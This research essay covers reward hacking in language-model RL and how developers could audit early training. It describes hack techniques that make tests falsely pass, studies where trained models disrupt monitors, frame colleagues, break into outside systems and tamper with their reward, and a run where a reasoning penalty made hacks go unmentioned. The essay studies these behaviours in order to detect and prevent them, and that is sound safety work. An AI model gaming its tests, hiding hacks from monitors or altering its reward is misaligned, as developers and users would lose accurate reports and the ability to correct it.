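Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used programming-contest problems and the same three hacks:

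- returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison in a test succeeds
- ending the program early with the code that signals success
- adding a configuration file that changes how the test software reports its results

To make training more efficient, they removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. This probably made honest successes rarer too.

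When the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most versions of the experiment. With documents instead of descriptions, the models hacked in rare cases before RL, while the corresponding models without the documents never did. RL then made hacking regular in both Olmo models, with both random seeds. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack with either seed.

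The agreement between seeds suggests that the outcome depends on the model's prior. The comparison doesn't show which part of the prior mattered, though, because the Olmo runs started from models without any post-training and the GPT-OSS runs started from finished reasoning models.

Wider misbehaviour was less consistent than hacking. The table gives the results for the Olmo models trained on documents. The overall score averages several tests, including whether a model disrupts a system that monitors it and whether it frames a colleague.

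| Model and seed | Overall misalignment | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from framing a colleague, and how often this happened varied widely between seeds. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others trained the same way, but in environments where the hacks did not work. The increase was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, whose comparison model had also become more misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents about hacking raised misalignment before RL began, which did not happen in Anthropic's study. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have come from training on those documents rather than from being rewarded for hacking.

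Hacking didn't always persist either. In one run, Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Undoing three days of training

These experiments deliberately made hacks easy to find, but companies also train on faulty tasks by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the RL run for Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to other tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model also added many disclaimers and caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty.

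Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. The model had carried the notes to the reviewer over to tasks where they had no obvious use, which makes them an example of a trait that spreads through shared parameters.

An early rollback discards little training because an amplified trait can grow quickly. Suppose a habit starts in 1% of rollouts and its odds triple every day. It appears in 21% of rollouts after three days and 96% after a week. Rolling back to the starting checkpoint returns it to 1%, but training on the same tasks would, on average, bring it back to 21% in three more days. Changing the tasks was therefore probably essential, although Anthropic didn't report a run that resumed without the changes.

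A habit may be harder to train away than to prevent. In *Investigating Reward Tampering*, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made it less likely to tamper with its reward in later ones, but did not eliminate the tampering.

A rollback also depends on noticing the habit in time. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in its training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's account, points out that such habits have so far developed gradually, which allows developers to catch them, and warns that this may change. One reason for concern is that a rare route with a higher reward can grow slowly at first and then surge, as in the two-route calculation.

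In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) investigated what might have happened without such precautions. They trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke into outside computer systems to get the answers to its task, and sometimes altered its own reward. The checkpoint it started from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

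Hacker-Opus appeared aligned on tests with no clear grader or no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to earn reward beyond the current task. It cheated most when it had no honest way to succeed. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, making tasks impossible raised its hacking rate from 37% to 97%.

This result shows that heavy training on hackable tasks can produce a general drive to satisfy graders. But it is an extreme case, because every environment in the mix was hackable. It also doesn't show whether a few early hacks determined this outcome or whether the model would have ended up the same way regardless of what it sampled first.

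### Hacking and reward-seeking

A hack can spread as a narrow trick or as part of a wider interest in reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a researcher at Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the answer. Reward hacking does not require this reasoning. The boat, for example, hacked its reward even though it had no concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking if it considers writing the expected outputs into its program but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

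Hacks that lead to the same result get the same reward, whether or not the model reasoned about the grader. If a model's early hacks follow from such reasoning, RL reinforces the reasoning along with the hacks. RL has no such reasoning to reinforce if the hacks come from a habit such as skipping difficult tests, which Højmark and colleagues give as an example of hacking without reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on Apollo's and OpenAI's test for reward-seeking, explains why the test gives the grader and another authority opposite preferences. A model taught only that its grader prefers one style of code might conclude that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments, so they fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on documents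 in which the grader prefers a feature f and the other authority prefers its opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

If R₁ is the share of the first copy's outputs that have the feature, and R₂ is the share for the second copy, the measure is

gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model favors the same option as the grader. Using log-odds instead of percentages allows comparisons between common and rare features. The features were Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better code.

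Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader rose over the run, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between these other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that RL increased the model's attention to its grader in particular, not just its responsiveness to instructions in general.

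In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The figures below are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It may therefore already have been acting as though finishing was what counted.

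As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the versions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models trained towards known goals. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each showed large gaps in favour of the authority it was trained to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The average gap was 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

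The o3 results are good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during RL, but they don't show that rare early successes caused it. One training run is not enough to separate chance from the effect of the starting checkpoint, and the measurements don't include how often successful rollouts reasoned about the grader.

The trend may not be general either, since vigji did not find it in Olmo 3. Golechha and colleagues showed that Olmo 3 can learn to hack, but their experiments gave the model both knowledge of the hacks and tasks where they worked. Its ordinary training may have offered fewer opportunities to hack.

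### Changing what the model tries first

The most direct remedy is to repair the tasks, which removes the reward for hacking and can make honest success possible. Anthropic reports that tasks that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings, and restored them only after repairs.

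Fixing every faulty environment is hard. By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Some faults also went undetected.

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what else a model learns when it hacks, rather than to prevent the hacking. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that hacking is acceptable, or even ask for it. A model that hacks under these instructions is obeying them, so its hacking seems less likely to carry over into other kinds of misbehaviour than if it were defying instructions. Developers then leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

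Anthropic's 2025 study found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues note that the protection is partial and that undesirable behaviour can still carry over. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, soonest with the prompt requesting it and latest with the prompt prohibiting it. On the tests for disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, misalignment rates were highest with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. Each prompt had only one run, so the differences could be due to chance.

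Inoculation therefore makes the first hack come sooner, in the hope that the model will hack from better motives. A broader proposal is to shape the motives with which a model explores throughout RL. If developers block an action that earns high reward, training still favours any way around the block. But many motives can lead to the same action, so developers may be able to encourage a better motive without lowering the reward.

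The softmax model partly supports this idea, because a motive that starts out ahead stays ahead if its rivals succeed equally often. But on a task with faulty tests, trying to please the grader would succeed more often than trying to help the user, and could eventually become the dominant motive.

Researchers have suggested several ways to influence motives:

- Training environments could give the model a way to report a hackable task, so that it has an honest response available.
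- A marker in the prompt could identify training that only teaches skills, so that the model does not apply habits from those tasks elsewhere.
- The algorithm could store changes to the model's character in a separate set of parameters, which developers could inspect and remove.

Geodesic Research focuses on the checkpoint before RL. It wants to find training data that makes a model less likely to explore misaligned patterns of thought, and less likely to learn them if it does. It also wants to keep any patterns the model does learn from spreading to new situations, and to prevent emergent misalignment. The group plans to prepare large open models in various ways, train them with RL on realistic agent tasks, and compare how well they resist misalignment. It has mainly used Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model.

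There is some evidence that the data a model is trained on before RL can change how often it hacks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating it. The models later hacked more or less often depending on what the documents said.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* measures safety-related behaviour in Gemini, including how often the model cheated, and reports that most of this behaviour came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from RL. The researchers caution against applying this result to other models or future versions of Gemini. In Hacker-Opus, by contrast, RL produced severe misbehaviour that the starting checkpoint never showed. The two results are compatible if the starting checkpoint's influence depends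 on how often the RL tasks reward cheating.

### Why a delay may not be enough

A common objection to all of these methods except repair is that a model will still find the hack with enough training. Suppose every task is hackable and better preparation reduces a model's rate of hacking from one in 10,000 attempts to one in a million. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the model has a 50% chance of producing its first hack within 7 steps at the higher rate and within about 680 at the lower. If only a tenth of the tasks are hackable, these figures become about 70 and 6,800. A long run could reach even 6,800 steps. Geodesic's simulations of honest work and hacking showed a similar delay, followed by a sharp shift to the hack.

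How much the delay helps depends on why the model was failing. If the task is hard but sound, the model may learn to succeed honestly before it finds a hack, which then has little or no advantage. But if the task is impossible, honest success never becomes more common, so the hack keeps its full advantage however late it appears. Better preparation and task repair therefore work best together.

A reply to *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that developers can leave some hackable tasks in place if they catch and punish cheating often enough that it isn't worth attempting. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, earning a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while a hack earns 1 if it escapes detection and −1 if it doesn't. Hacking then has a higher expected reward only if it escapes detection more than 65% of the time.

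This calculation assumes that the model can't tell which tasks have weak checks. If it can, it may learn to cheat only on those, and the average detection rate will no longer deter cheating there. Similarly, another commenter argues that a model that never hacks in training on repaired tasks might be unwilling to cheat, or might cheat only when it benefits from doing so, and that deployment will offer opportunities that training did not.

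Given gating, a model that never cheated should have no cheating to reinforce. According to the commentary, this is true in theory but doubtful in practice. One respondent adds that clever shortcuts and exploits lie on a continuum, and a capable model may move along it after being rewarded for something fairly innocent. A sufficiently capable model might also influence which behaviours it explores, and therefore which ones training can reward.

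Removing a bad trait before RL is also difficult. Deleting the fine-tuning examples that show it often doesn't work, and *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines why. According to *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*, a summary of the post, traits persisted after filtering, and the team proposed seven possible reasons. One is ordinary generalisation, in which a model infers the trait from examples that don't show it directly. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by a model that has it. Others concern the mix of prompts and the character that the remaining examples suggest.

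Even a filter that removes most of a trait may leave enough for RL to amplify. If filtering reduces a trait from 1% of rollouts to 0.01%, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step will still sample it about once every ten steps.

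## How early training could be audited

When Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview, it had to discard three days of training. An audit that tracked a model's first successes could find bad habits sooner and help establish whether they came from the starting checkpoint or from luck. Researchers have tried some of the steps below, and Geodesic has proposed others as research questions. The rest are ideas based on the theory of early successes, not established practice.

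| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Before RL, measure how common each known route is and how much reward it earns | Tried, for example by Apollo Research and its co-authors |
| 2. Keep and read the first success on every hard task | Constructed, though Tan read a few outputs at each checkpoint |
| 3. Sort successes by route and track each route's share | Tried by Zhao and colleagues for answer formats |
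| 4. Branch several short runs from one early checkpoint | Proposed by Geodesic, and tried with two or three seeds |
| 5. Remove or replace a suspect first success and rerun | Constructed, though Geodesic has suggested rejecting bad early steps |
| 6. Decide in advance what triggers a repair or a rollback | Constructed, though Anthropic has carried out both |

### Measuring routes before RL

A developer can start by listing the known ways to earn reward on each kind of task. Asking the model to cheat helps, since in EleutherAI's tests Qwen found many exploits on request that it rarely used otherwise. The developer then samples ordinary rollouts from the starting checkpoint and records how often each method appears and how much reward it earns.

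If a route has probability p, the chance that n rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so an auditor needs about 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the route at least once. A modest test might use 16 attempts at each of 40 problems, which is 640 rollouts.

| Rate of the route | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 640 rollouts miss it |
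|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 600 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 94% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 99.9% |

A test of this size is therefore reliable down to about 0.5%, but a large training run will sample much rarer routes. According to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the AI company Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts during four weeks of RL on its Beam model. A route with a steady rate of one in a million would have appeared about 100 times.

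Finding that route beforehand would take about 3 million rollouts. The Beam run averaged more than that per day, so a company that can afford such a run can probably afford the test as well. But the route may work on only a few tasks, and a test that omits those tasks will miss it no matter how many rollouts it includes.

Measuring a route's selective advantage takes far more data than detecting the route. Suppose a model solves a task 28% of the time and uses a certain route in 1% of rollouts. A sample of 300 rollouts will probably contain the route, but only about three times. Estimating its success rate to within six percentage points takes about 220 rollouts that use it, which means sampling about 22,000 in total.

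If the developer supplied the opening of each response, using Chen and colleagues' method, 220 rollouts would be enough to estimate the success rate. The developer would need ordinary sampling only to find out how common the route is. The estimate assumes that the model does equally well whether or not it wrote the opening itself.

### A test of whether RL will have a signal

A check that takes much less compute measures only whether a checkpoint's attempts still vary enough for it to learn from them. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems for up to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained five checkpoints with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using three seeds for each.

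| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Developers often start RL from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst choice. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. With a success rate of p and g rollouts per group, the chance of such a group is

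(1 − p)^g + p^g

More than half of groups are expected to give no signal when p is below 8.3% for groups of 8, or 4.2% for groups of 16. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, the success rate had dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups would give no signal, which helps explain why the model struggled to recover, but not why its success rate dropped.

The test has two stages. Before RL, it flags any checkpoint with an entropy below 0.18 nats. During RL, it flags a run if the lowest entropy among five test problems falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 saves 62.5% of the compute that the full run would use.

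The evidence for these particular thresholds is weak, since Aphale and Liu chose them using the same Qwen runs. The first stage flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which they recommend. In the seed they used for calibration, neither stage flags the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, although it had the second-worst result. The damage also looks smaller in their more thorough final evaluation, where pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch one.

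A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solved between 35% and 41% of problems before RL, far above the 8.3% threshold. None of its four checkpoints had an average entropy below 0.18 nats, and all four improved slightly with RL. These results fit the explanation but don't test whether the thresholds can identify a failing checkpoint in another model.

High entropy doesn't guarantee success either. On the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, a fine-tuning technique that spreads some probability over all tokens. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but the best pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%. They argue that the technique adds variety without adding useful alternatives.

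Even a reliable entropy test would show only whether RL is likely to have a signal. A checkpoint with highly varied outputs could still cheat in most of its successful attempts. The formula for identical rewards is more useful for the rest of the audit because it identifies the tasks where a first success matters most. With groups of 16, those are the tasks the model solves less than about 4% of the time.

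### Reading and sorting the first successes

Storing every rollout costs little compared with generating it. If each of Beam's 100 million rollouts contained 80 kilobytes of text, they would total about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The record should also include each rollout's reward and advantage, the checkpoint that produced it and the other rollouts in its group. An auditor would need these to tell how strongly the algorithm reinforced what the model did.

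Reading the rollouts takes much longer. A run with 10,000 hard tasks produces up to 10,000 first successes, and at ten minutes each, reading them would take almost 1,700 hours. Auditors could instead read a random sample of 300, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing any given route that accounts for at least 1% of first successes. Language models could screen the rest.

Auditors can estimate which routes the starting checkpoint was most likely to take by looking at the first success on each of many tasks. The route behind any single first success is mostly luck, but if cheating accounts for a tenth of the policy's successes on each of 1,000 tasks, about 100 of the first successes will be cheats. The estimate works as long as the first successes come before training on other tasks has changed the model much.

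Auditors can then sort later successes by route and track how each route's share changes. Zhao and colleagues did this with a simple text search. For code, auditors could also run hidden tests that training doesn't use, which would expose a lookup table regardless of how the model described it.

Where no simple check exists, a language model can classify the rollouts, but its mistakes matter a great deal for rare routes. Suppose 1% of successes are cheats, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest solutions. It will flag 5.9% of successes, and only 15% of those will be cheats. If auditors know both error rates, they can recover the true share:

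(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 1%. If the actual false alarm rate is 6% but the auditors assume 5%, the same calculation gives about 2.2%. They therefore need to check a sample of supposedly honest solutions by hand, as well as the flagged ones.

### Branching several runs from one checkpoint

If a suspicious route takes an early lead, the developer can test whether this was due to chance by going back to a checkpoint from before the first success and starting several short runs that differ only in the random seed. If the same route leads in nearly all of them, the checkpoint or the tasks probably favour it. If the leading route varies between runs, chance plays a large part.

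One of Geodesic's open questions is how the traits that emerge from RL on language models vary between runs and depend on the first few steps. Researchers have run a few seeds from one checkpoint, as Golechha and colleagues did with two, but this is rarely enough to show whether one route is more likely to win. If two routes are equally likely, three runs will all end with the same one 25% of the time. Rejecting an even split at the usual 5% significance level takes at least six runs, all agreeing.

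The number of branches depends on how strong a preference the developer wants to detect. These figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference:

| Odds that one route wins over the other | Branches needed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | About 70 |
| 3 to 1 | About 30 |
| 9 to 1 | About 12 |

For a 2 to 1 preference, the calculation compares a winning probability of 2/3 with one of 1/2. The number of branches is approximately

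[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]²

which is about 68. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

Seventy branches that each repeated the first day of a four-week run would use as much compute as two and a half full runs. Fewer branches could be enough if the audit looked only for large effects, or if it got more information from each branch by recording every route's share instead of only which route is ahead. If a dangerous route wins in one run in five, a developer who runs 14 branches has a 96% chance of seeing it win at least once.

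Using a smaller model would also take less compute, but the result might not transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, RL favoured different answer formats in a smaller and a larger model. Results from branching on a small set of tasks might not transfer either, because the other tasks no longer influence the shared parameters.

Short branches of a training run can't establish lock-in, because a better approach may take thousands of steps to overtake the one that was ahead early on. Forecasts from an early window of training have the same limitation.

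### Removing a success and rejecting early steps

Branching shows how much outcomes vary, but not whether one particular success caused the result. To test that, the developer could return to the checkpoint just before the success, remove that success from the batch and continue training.

The effect of removing a suspect success depends on how the developer removes it. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, setting its reward to zero makes all the rewards equal, so the group has no effect. If the developer deletes the successful rollout after GRPO has calculated the advantages, the 15 failures each keep an advantage of −0.26. Training then pushes probability away from those failures and towards everything else, which could include the suspect route.

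Replacing the success with one that takes a different route is harder. If the policy can't produce such a success, the developer has to get one from a person or another model. Zhu and Han found that training on text the model wouldn't have written can do harm, so a worse result after the replacement might come from using such text rather than from the different route.

A single rerun without the suspect success is weak evidence of its effect, because reruns can end differently even when nothing is changed. In an asynchronous system like Beam's, even reusing the seed may not reproduce a run, because the order in which rollouts finish can affect which ones the algorithm uses next. The developer needs two sets of runs, one with the success and one without it. If training settles on the route in two thirds of runs with the success and one third of runs without it, detecting the difference takes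 about 34 runs in each set. If the rates are 90% and 50%, about 20 in each set are enough.

Removing one success will often make little difference, since at 1,024 rollouts per step a model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts will soon cheat again. A more useful experiment would remove every success achieved by cheating for the first 50 or 100 steps. This tests whether the model can learn an honest route in the meantime, and whether cheating grows again once those successes are no longer removed.

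Geodesic asks, as an open question, whether developers could "rejection sample" early steps by discarding bad starts and continuing only from good ones. There is some reason to explore this, because the first few steps could change the outcome in Geodesic's simulations.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a good start is. If successful cheats are ten times as common as honest successes, as in the earlier coding example, the first success is honest in only one run in 11. One honest success usually isn't enough, because unless the first update was very large, the next success is still about ten times as likely to be a cheat as to be honest. At those odds, the chance that the first three successes are all honest is one in 1,331.

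Discarding individual cheats wastes much less training than discarding whole runs, because the developer throws away about ten cheats for every honest success but never has to start again. But this amounts to changing the reward. If the developer can reliably recognise every cheat, it is simpler to stop rewarding cheats throughout training. Rejecting early steps would be most useful when a check, such as careful reading by experts, is too expensive to apply to the whole run.

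### Deciding in advance when to intervene

Before training starts, developers should decide under what conditions they will intervene. Once it is under way, they will have spent more money and may be watching scores rise, which gives them reasons to explain a warning away. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments even though they had no fixed plan to defend.

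One confirmed case of a model succeeding without doing what the task requires is enough reason to repair or remove that task, since the fault will remain whatever happens to the model. A rollback makes sense when the behaviour has also changed the model in a way that repairing the task won't undo. A strong sign of this is that the habit appears on tasks where it earns no reward, as when Mythos Preview wrote notes to a reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer.

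For gradual changes, auditors can set a numerical threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a route accounts for 1% of successes before RL, and auditors classify 300 successes at each of 50 checkpoints. If the route's share doesn't change, they should find about three cases at each checkpoint. If they raise the alarm at 11 or more, the chance of any false alarm across all 50 checks is about 1.5%. Once the route reaches 5% of successes, a single check has a nearly 90% chance of triggering the alarm.

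If the route's odds triple every day, as in the earlier rollback example, its probability reaches 8% after two days, and a check on the second day would almost certainly catch it. A looser rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint would produce at least one false alarm in 50 checks 92% of the time, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

Some behaviour should prompt a response without first reaching a frequency threshold. For example, a developer could pause a run after one confirmed attempt to break into an outside system or alter the reward, then decide how far to roll back training.

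A rollback also requires a checkpoint from the right moment. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so saving its weights at two bytes each takes about one terabyte. To resume RL exactly, the optimiser's running averages must be saved too, and these can take several times as much space. Storing fifty complete checkpoints would still cost far less than repeating the training.

### What an audit could miss

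Auditors who count the known routes to success can still miss others. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough idea of how often further successes will use a route the auditors haven't seen. It divides the number of routes that appeared exactly once by the total number of successes. If auditors sort 500 successes and find ten routes with one example each, about 2% of further successes should use an unseen route. The estimate doesn't show what those routes are, and it fails if the auditors put two different routes in one category.

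Motives are even harder to audit, because two different motives can produce identical behaviour throughout training, as in Geodesic's third simulation. Auditors would have to test checkpoints in situations where the motives lead to different choices, as Højmark and colleagues did.

Written reasoning can help with an audit, but training can make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

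An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. But if the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the total, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

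Developers should therefore compare the reasoning with what the solution actually does, and should avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that looks clean.

Discarding suspicious runs creates a related problem, even if training never penalizes the reasoning. Suppose 30% of runs learn to cheat openly, 5% learn to cheat and conceal it, and 65% stay honest. A detector catches 90% of the open cheats and 20% of the concealed ones, with no false alarms. If the developer discards every run it flags, cheating runs fall from 35% of all runs to about 10% of those that remain. But concealed cheats now make up 57% of the cheating runs, up from 14%.

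Selection is still worthwhile in this example because it removes most of the cheating runs. Using the same detector to certify the remaining runs would be a mistake, since they are the ones it didn't flag. A developer could reserve a second method, such as expert reading or hidden tests, solely for measuring how many cheats remain.

Language models that grade or classify rollouts can also pass on their own traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model using only numerical scores from another model, the judge. It traces how a judge's hidden trait can affect those scores and accumulate in the trained model over 80 steps. The trait's signal was only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. A classifier that only labels stored rollouts doesn't pose this risk, but it becomes part of the reward once developers use its labels to discard successes.

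### What outside assessors can see

Companies have often given outside assessors only a model that was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because recent incidents arose much earlier in development. It also warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently. To carry out the audit above, an assessor would need early checkpoints, their rollouts and rewards, and enough computing power to branch the run.

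Anthropic's arrangement, as described, comes closest to an audit of early training. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

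This kind of access could include early RL checkpoints, but neither the promise nor the phrase "employee-like" guarantees it. Auditors with access might also be unable to publish their evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Details of an early training run would probably be just as commercially sensitive. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough, citing its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's power to withdraw access.

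OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will assess models throughout training, partly to see whether training encourages the models to subvert oversight. This is the closest of OpenAI's projects to an audit of early RL. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might not be able to reach a firm conclusion.

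Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks for a pilot assessment with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training runs. If those transcripts include the start of RL, Transluce could read the first successes and sort them by how the model reached them. The listed terms don't mention intermediate checkpoints, which Transluce would need to branch a run, though it can ask for more access. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

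OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access at that level, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both report that the programme falls short of it.

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors "early checkpoints" of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Those checkpoints could have been saved weeks before release but still long after the first successes. Højmark and colleagues' joint study with OpenAI is a clearer precedent for auditing early training because it compared o3 checkpoints from different stages of RL. However, it did not trace the model's behaviour back to the first rewarded rollouts.
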